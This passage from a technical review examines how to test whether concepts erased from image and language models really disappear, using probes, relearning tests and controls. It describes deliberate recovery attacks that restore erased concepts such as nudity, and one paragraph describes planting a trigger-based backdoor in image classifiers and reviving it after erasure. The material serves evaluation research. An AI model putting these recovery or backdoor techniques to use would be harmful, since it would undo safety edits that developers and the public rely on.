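However, the classifier was given the whole picture, including the parts that the edited model had not drawn. The blank box was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, so it covered only 19% of the area. A garbage truck is still easy to recognize when part of its side is missing. Interpreting the rates requires knowing the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures with the box left blank or filled with something irrelevant. If that accuracy were 60%, the edited models would have added only a few percentage points.

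Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the box alone matched the concept. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. This is a better measure of what the edited model drew, but the scores are hard to interpret. With ordinary prompts, gradient ascent's images averaged 24.3 even though the classifier almost never found the concept in them. A score of about 24 inside the box may therefore mean the concept isn't there.

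Even a convincing fill may not come from memory. A model unlearned with Task Vector resisted the optimized embedding but still inpainted recognizable parts of *The Starry Night*. A model could do some of this by continuing the swirls at the edge of the box, even if it had never been trained on a Van Gogh.

### Adding noise and keeping the best image

The noise probe is attractive because its input contains no information about the concept beyond the ordinary prompt. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise, used CLIP to choose the one most like the concept, and gave only that image to the classifier.

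As with repeated sampling of text, choosing the best of 24 images can raise the rate a lot by itself, for example from 1% to 21% if the images are independent. The baseline should therefore be the best of 24 ordinary images from the same edited model, not the rate for single images.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same probe on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. The probe succeeded in 4% of cases on average with one image at the default setting, and in 39% when the best of 24 images was kept. Some of this difference comes from the stronger noise settings among the 24, but comparing the 39% with a rate for single images would still be misleading.

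The extra noise may also matter less than it seems, because Lu and colleagues' ordinary test used a sampler that adds no noise after the start. With a standard setting that does add noise, the concept appeared in 18.3% of images after UCE, compared with 21.9% for their probe. For ESD-u, the probe made more difference, raising the rate from 13.8% to 27.7%. Since users can choose samplers that add noise, a developer should include them in the ordinary test.

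Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the edited model some chance of drawing the concept. The proof assumes that the model's predictions for some noisy images still contain a weak signal of the concept. It therefore explains how noise could reveal remaining knowledge, but doesn't show that any remains.

### What the model draws as erasure gets stronger

Lu and colleagues also tracked how the images that models generated from a concept's name changed as the concept was erased more strongly. They generated 25 images per concept, used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, and measured how far the average of these lists had moved from the original model's average.

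The distance grew roughly linearly for gradient ascent and Task Vector, but rose and then leveled off for both versions of ESD. Gradient ascent and Task Vector also tended to replace each concept with one substitute, whereas ESD's replacement images were more varied and resembled those the model generates without a prompt.

ESD's fixed target should produce this leveling off. In the earlier toy model, where each step removes 10% of the remaining gap, the prediction moves 65% of the way to the target in 10 steps, 88% in 20 and 99% in 40. Gradient ascent has no target, so it keeps moving the model. Task Vector also has no target. It multiplies a fixed change in the weights by a number, its strength, so a larger number moves the model further along the same line.

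The shape of a method's curve doesn't show when to stop unlearning. ESD's curve can flatten while the concept is still in the model, because it only tracks what the model generates when the prompt contains the concept's name. After ESD-x, an optimized embedding brought the concept back in 65.9% of images. A rising curve doesn't show that more of the concept is being removed either. Once gradient ascent has removed the concept from the images, further distance may just be damage.

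### Putting the original model's activations back

SAE-Audit, a method Shi and colleagues published in November 2026, changes the network's activations but leaves the prompt and the weights the same. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features respond mainly to one concept, such as cats.

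The audit compares the original and edited models in these steps:

1. Generate images from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog. Keep the cases where the original model draws the cat and the edited model doesn't.
2. Choose the three places in the network where the original model responds most strongly to the concept, and train an SAE on the original model's activations at each place.
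3. Choose ten features at each place that respond to the concept in the original model but respond less in the edited one.
4. Add the original model's average response on these 30 features to the edited model's activations during generation, multiplied by a strength chosen on separate scenes.

The score for choosing features is

score = consistency × (1 − share of the response that remains)

Consistency is the average difference between a feature's responses to "cat" and "dog", divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the average difference is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, consistency is 2. If the edited model's average difference is 0.5, a quarter of the response remains and the score is 1.5.

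As a control, Shi and colleagues assigned the same values to other features picked at random. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

They tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, which makes 78 combinations. Eleven dropped out because too few cases met the conditions in step 1, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept. They ran the other 67 twice, with two ways of choosing the places in step 2. One ranks places by how consistent the response to the concept is, and the other by how large it is compared with the background activity. These are some of the results for UCE, with the random control's rate in brackets:

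| Concept | Places ranked by consistency | Places ranked by relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 76% (0%) | 68% (0%) |
| Bicycle | 24% (3%) | 100% (0%) |
| Truck | 0% (0%) | 62% (0%) |
| Fire hydrant | 92% (4%) | 88% (8%) |
| Nudity | 55% (0%) | 59% (5%) |
| Spider-Man | 10% (0%) | 55% (0%) |
| Seurat | 6% (0%) | 78% (0%) |
| Van Gogh | 0% (0%) | 15% (0%) |
| Monet | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The paper's main table shows only the stronger of the two results for each combination. By that count, 40 of the 67 combinations recovered. These include 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters and logos. When the two rankings are counted separately, 22 combinations recovered under one and 37 under the other. Shi and colleagues also made some design choices after seeing test results, and describe this set of experiments as exploratory.

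They therefore ran a fresh test on cats and UCE, fixing the features, strength and threshold before generating any test images. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 28%, and in none of the 48 random-control images. The 15% rate is far below 76% and would not have met the 20-point requirement. But the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 images from the original model, because the fresh test included cases that the earlier one would have filtered out.

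Human ratings of cat images were more favorable. Raters recognized a cat in 12 of 20 images with the chosen features, compared with 2 of 20 for the random control and 18 of 20 for the original model. The cat result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the detector.

The detector was less reliable for other concepts. When the chosen features brought back bicycles in 100% of images, repeated frames often filled the picture and left no room for the person specified in the prompt. For Seurat, the audit of the UCE model mostly brought back dots rather than his style. The detection rate fell from 78% to 22% when Shi and colleagues gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, while the original model's rate stayed at 89%.

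The 0% rates for Monet don't show that his style is gone either. Shi and colleagues also tried adding the full average difference in activations instead of selecting features. Doing this at the places ranked by relative size raised Monet's rate after ESD-u from 0% to 88%, although the images generally had his brushwork without his composition. They write that an audit's failure to recover a concept never proves that the concept is gone.

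### When the probe supplies the concept

A successful probe shows that the edited model can produce the concept with a certain kind of help. It shows that the model remembers the concept only if the help would not have been enough for a model that never learned it. The probes differ a great deal in how much help they give:

| Probe | What the edited model receives | How the concept could get in |
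|---|---|---|
| Added noise | An ordinary prompt and extra noise | CLIP selects images that happen to resemble it |
| SAE-Audit | A fixed change to its activations | The change comes from the original model's response to it |
| Textual Inversion | An optimized embedding | The embedding is fitted to pictures of it |
| Completion | A noisy, partly generated picture | The original model drew the first steps |
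| Inpainting | 81% of a finished picture | The concept is already visible |

Textual Inversion is an especially doubtful test because it was designed to personalize image models, for example by teaching them to draw a particular object from a few photographs. If it can teach a model something new, using it to bring back an erased concept doesn't prove that the model had kept the concept. Lu and colleagues later added a probe with a similar weakness. It trains a classifier to recognize the concept in partly denoised images, then uses the classifier's gradient to steer generation toward that concept.

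Other probes work backward from a picture to the starting noise that would produce it. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) found starting noise from which edited models generate high-quality images of erased concepts, and concludes that the information persists. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) reports that with this kind of probe, most of the erased classes reappeared more than half the time, even with an empty prompt. But noise calculated from a picture of a horse can contain much of that picture. A model that could rebuild almost any image this way would also test positive for animals absent from its training data.

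Shi and colleagues' data show that their audit can introduce the concept it tests for. They applied an early version of their cat features to a model that ESD-x had edited to forget cats, and prompted it for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 with random features and 2 with no added features. The prompts didn't mention cats, so the added activations had done more than reconnect the word "cat" to its pictures.

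Even so, the activations can't specify where a cat's ears or legs should go, because the audit adds the same values at every position in the image and at every step. This may be why some images showed cat fur with no cat. When people recognize a whole cat, the edited model must have supplied its shape. The model may have retained that shape from before the edit, or adapted it from dogs and other animals it can still draw.

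The random features rule out only the possibility that any disturbance of the same kind would bring the concept back. They contain no information about cats, so they can't show how much the chosen features added. Measuring that requires a control model that never learned the concept and receives the same probe. Suppose Textual Inversion produces the concept in 71% of an edited model's images. If the control reaches only 5%, the edited model has almost certainly kept some of the concept, but if the control reaches 65%, the probe has mostly taught the model the concept.

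The control is also needed to interpret low scores. Lu and colleagues expect a model that has truly lost a concept not to produce it under any circumstances, but an optimized embedding might make even a model that had never seen a church draw one. If such a model scored 30%, gradient ascent's 0.6% would be a sign of over-forgetting.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues use this kind of control. Both compare the edited models with the original, which shows how much an edit changed but not how much a model without the concept could do. Some experiments described earlier included a retrained model, such as Alberti and colleagues' digits model trained without the T-shirt, but the researchers didn't run these probes on it. On TOFU, the retrained model's correct guesses showed that most of NPO's leaks were not evidence of memory.

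Retraining Stable Diffusion without a concept would be very expensive. Separately trained networks also use different internal features, so the original model's response to cats would be meaningless in a network trained from scratch. A control for SAE-Audit therefore has to start from the same trained model as the edited one. A developer could make two copies of an existing image model, teach one an invented character and then erase the character from it. The other copy would get the same extra training without the character and serve as the control. TOFU does much the same with fictitious authors.

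When a probe doesn't depend on internal features, the developer can check it with even less work by running it on the unedited model with a concept too new to have been in that model's training data. If Textual Inversion gets the unedited model to draw the new concept as often as it gets the edited model to draw the erased one, its success with the erased concept is weak evidence that the concept is still in the model. The new concept should be about as hard to draw as the erased one, since a character made of simple shapes may be easier to teach than Van Gogh's style.

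## Testing whether the concept returns after further training

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and records how quickly the concept comes back. Unlike the probes described so far, this test changes the model's weights. It matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and bring the concept back, on purpose or by accident.

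### What relearning speed measures

Relearning speed measures, in training steps, how close the unlearned model's weights still are to those of a model that has the concept. The number of steps isn't proportional to the distance. In the earlier toy model, where each step removes 10% of the remaining gap, it takes 7 steps to shrink a gap of 0.2 to 0.1 and 29 steps to shrink a gap of 2 to 0.1, so a model that starts ten times as far away needs only about four times as many steps.

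In real networks, distance from the original model and resistance to relearning are still related. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that an unlearned image classifier's resistance to relearning can be predicted from the distance between its weights and the original model's, and from whether the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The margin-cliff study found something similar in language models, where answers came back more easily if the unlearned model's margin had stayed further above the retrained model's. But Cheng and Amiri (2026) report in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* that models in the same low-loss region can still differ substantially on privacy measures.

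### Comparing with a retrained model

A number of steps means little by itself, because the same training might teach the concept to a model that never had it. The tester therefore gives a retrained model the same examples, optimizer and step size, and counts the steps that each model needs to reach a set level. For an image model, the level could be a recognizable church in 60% of images, provided that the original model can reach it. The images or questions used for scoring should differ from the training examples, or a model could pass by memorizing them. One usable score is the share of the training that the unlearned model can skip:

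training saved = 1 − (steps for the unlearned model / steps for the retrained model)

Suppose the unlearned model reaches the level in 20 steps, the retrained model needs 200 and the original needs none. The unlearned model needs 90% fewer steps than the retrained model (1 − 20/200). It must have kept something that the retrained model lacks, so the developer shouldn't call the concept gone, even if the ordinary outputs show no trace of it.

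If the unlearned model needed 20 steps and the retrained model only 25, the saving would be 20%. The concept would be easy to learn from these examples, and a difference of five steps could come from chance. The developer would have to repeat the test with several retrained models. If they needed between 18 and 32 steps, the unlearned model's result would be within their range. That still wouldn't prove that the concept was gone, because the models learn it too quickly in this test for a difference to show. Using fewer examples or a smaller step size might reveal one. If the unlearned model needed 400 steps and the retrained model 200, the saving would be negative, which would suggest over-forgetting or general damage.

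When nobody can afford a retrained model, the invented-character control from the previous section works here too.

### Accidental return

People who have no interest in the erased concept can bring it back by accident. A company might fine-tune a published image model on its own pictures, or a developer might update a model after unlearning. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* that such harmless training can undo the erasure, an effect they called concept resurgence.

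They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen material of the same general kind. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of others. In another they erased automobiles, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on other objects. These are the shares of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept in version 1.4:

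| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | After | Objects, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

SalUn had barely erased the objects, so its last two figures are weak evidence about resurgence. The main results don't include a control model that never learned the concepts. This is a minor weakness for celebrities, because the fine-tuning pictures left out the erased people and the model couldn't have learned their faces from them.

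Very little further training can bring an erased concept back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 images brought some of them back. Some edited models also produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile when the prompt asked for an airplane. Iron Man, a copyrighted character, returned less often. With ESD, the rate at which he appeared rose from 0% to 10%.

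To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified diffusion model that multiplies the noisy image by a matrix to predict the noise. Erasure sets the part of the matrix that handles the concept to zero. If the fine-tuning gradients overlap with that part, they start to fill it in again. The gradient there is at least

2 × √(1 − *a*) × overlap

where *a* is the share of the image's variance that survives at a given noise level. The overlap runs from 0, when a fine-tuning direction is at right angles to the concept, to 1. At *a* = 0.75 and an overlap of 0.1, the gradient is at least 0.1. The resulting change in the weights is at least this gradient divided by the curvature of the loss, so it is larger where the loss is flat. With a curvature of 0.4, the change is at least 0.25.

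They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever fine-tuning overlaps with the concept at all. The formula supports a weaker claim, because its lower limit on resurgence depends on the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least. If even one direction has no overlap with the concept, that limit is zero. The simplified model also has no prompts, so it can't explain why the methods differ so much.

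After UCE, fine-tuning a small add-on to the network caused no resurgence, and fine-tuning the full set of weights caused a little. UCE probably resists resurgence because it edits only the weights that connect the prompt to the image. But a developer who tested only for accidental resurgence would overestimate how well UCE erases concepts, since an optimized embedding easily brings them back.

Later studies found that forgotten material also returned by accident in other kinds of model. Siddiqui and colleagues unlearned individual training images from classifiers, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained on only the retain set has already learned from that data, so there is no obvious reason why more training on it would teach the model the forgotten images' labels.

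For language models, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked what kind of harmless text brings an answer back. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then tested whether it could give the authors' full names when told where and when they were born. They fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. These questions included the authors' names.
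- Questions that asked for full names in the same form, but about other authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors brought back nothing, even after many steps. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored the forgotten names within a few updates. Those questions didn't contain the names, so the names must have come from the model. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but fine-tuning on the same questions could restore them completely.

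Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure in fine-tuning data does more than a shared topic to bring back an erased subject. Filtering that data for mentions of the subject may therefore not prevent its return. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced this relearning and made forgetting faster.

### Deliberate recovery

An attacker can choose the training data and settings that restore the concept fastest. Training the model this way is the relevant test for a developer who wants to publish the weights of a model that once had a dangerous ability. The test matters much less if outsiders can only send prompts.

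Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to reactivate ten kinds of object that ESD or UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion. One of their attacks is DreamBooth, a technique for personalizing image models, which trained the edited model on example pictures of the object for 500 steps. The other, ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's objective. It takes about 200 steps to move the prediction for the object's name toward the object instead of away from it. A classifier then recognized the objects in these shares of images:

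| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress a concept without removing the ability to draw it. The speed of the attacks fits that view, but Liu and Zhang didn't run the attacks on a model that had never learned the objects. Like Textual Inversion, DreamBooth can teach a model something new, and some results show this. After DreamBooth, the models edited with ESD had an average score of 0.67 for how well images matched an artist's style, compared with the original model's 0.22. DreamBooth can't have recovered the extra similarity from the original model, because the original model never showed it.

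ESD-Attack could be stronger evidence, depending on which model supplies its target. The formula seems to use the original model, in which case the edited model is copying one that can still draw the object, but the text says the target comes from the edited model itself. If the text is correct, the attack brings in no new pictures, and the return from 0.5% to 76.7% is hard to explain unless ESD left most of the concept in place.

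Each attack took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed attacks that tried to restore the concept of cassette players, which were recognizable in only 6.75% of the original model's images, so these times show how little compute the training needs but not how long a good recovery takes.

### Separating memory from new learning

Any capable model can learn a concept from enough examples. If a concept returns after further training, this counts as evidence of retained knowledge only if a control model that never learned the concept still scores low on it after the same training.

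Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in image classifiers by stamping a trigger on 1% of the training images and giving them a false label, so that the trained model gave that label to images with the trigger. Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, then lowered the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the type of trigger. When the edit was in the last layer, one training step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger brought the rate back to between 76% and 100%. (Undoing a middle-layer edit took five steps.) In a model that had never been trained on the trigger, the same single step left the rate at 1–2%, so eight examples can't teach the trigger in one step, and the edited model must still have contained the backdoor.

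In other cases, the control learns a lot. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, a study from September 2026, tried to bring back a forgotten class without using any images. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features, and its last layer assigns the features to a class. Their audit leaves the rest of the network alone and retrains only this layer:

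1. Generate random lists of features and let the last layer classify them.
2. For each remaining class, keep the lists that the layer classifies most and least confidently.
3. Relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class, and train the last layer on both groups.

They ran the audit on a ten-class image dataset, forgetting each class in turn. The retrained row is the control:

| Model | Forgotten class, before audit | After audit | Other classes, before audit | After audit |
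|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 32.7% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |

SCRUB rose from 0% to 33.2%, but the control, a retrained model that had never seen the class, gained almost as much, so the rise doesn't by itself show that erasure failed. Images of an unfamiliar class tend to produce uncertain predictions, and the audit relabels uncertain regions as the missing class. DELETE and Bad Teacher regained far more than the control.

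Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and damage in a relearning score:

score = 2 × *K* × *R* / (*K* + *R*)

*R* is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and *K* is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. Using the averages in the table, DELETE scores 0.96 and both SCRUB and the retrained model score 0.49. Subtracting the control leaves 0.47 for DELETE and nearly zero for SCRUB. (The published scores are the highest for any single class, so they are larger.)

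The audit didn't raise DELETE's accuracy above the control's on every dataset. On one with 200 classes, DELETE's average accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 33.8%, below the control's 39.4%. Judging a method therefore requires a matching control for each dataset.

### Training budgets and rankings

Relearning results also depend on how much training the tester allows. Yoon and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark, which had concluded that text on the forgotten topic restores it best. The benchmark trained models for one pass through each set of texts, but the sets differed in size, so models received more updates from the larger ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured.

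When the comparison was repeated with the same number of steps for every set, and recovery was measured by its highest value at any step, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the concept about as well as passages about him. Taking the highest value favors runs that fluctuate more, so a control should be scored the same way.

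A fixed training budget makes a comparison fair, but the result may not hold for other kinds of training. In Liu and Zhang's experiment, ESD-Attack restored more of the concept after ESD than after UCE, while DreamBooth restored more after UCE, so testing with only one attack could not have established which erasure was harder to reverse. Developers should report the whole recovery curve for several kinds of training, and limit any claim of resistance to the optimizers, data and number of steps they tested.

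### When slow relearning comes from damage

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the recovery curve into a single number and use it as an aim for unlearning. At each epoch of relearning, they measure how far the error on the forget set is above the error of a fully trained model, then add up the differences. In one comparison, relearning for 100 epochs gave these scores:

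| Model | Relearning convergence delay |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 44.91 |
| Trained on random labels for the forget set | 30.82 |
| SCRUB | 8.37 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 4.32 |

The retrained model's error therefore averaged about 0.45 above its final level, compared with 0.04 for the model that was only fine-tuned.

The sum depends on both the speed of relearning and the starting error. If the error falls by 10% each epoch, a model that starts at 1 scores about 10 and one that starts at 0.5 scores about 5, although both improve at the same rate. A damaged model can also score well because it learns everything slowly. SalUn had a high delay on a 200-class dataset after forgetting 30% of the training images, but its accuracy on the retain set was only 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model.

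Testing the retained abilities catches this kind of damage, but teaching both models a new concept is a more direct check. If the unlearned model takes three times as long as the retrained one to learn both the erased concept and the new one, its resistance isn't specific to the erased concept. A test with an unrelated concept can miss damage confined to concepts close to the erased one, so the new concept should resemble it.

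Tran and Woo try to make the delay before relearning long. They prove that, for a convex loss and plain gradient descent, the delay is at most the condition number (the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest) times the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its minimum. They try to raise the starting loss with weak gradient ascent, and to raise the condition number by mixing a little random noise into the weights at every step. A higher upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay, but both techniques slowed relearning in their tests on classifiers. On the 200-class task, the average difference from the retrained model over several accuracy and privacy measures was 0.024 with noise alone, compared with 0.115 for SalUn. For data unlearning, the right target is still the retrained model's delay rather than the longest possible one.

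The slower relearning didn't carry over to Stable Diffusion. Adding noise to ESD lowered the share of nude images from 41% to 22%, but it also shortened the relearning delay slightly, from 538 to 524. Adding gradient ascent as well shortened it to 517. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam, which they used for relearning because plain gradient descent can't train this model. Adam scales the update for each weight separately, which probably cancels some of the uneven curvature that the noise was meant to create. An attacker would probably use Adam too, so slower relearning under plain gradient descent offers little protection for a published image model.
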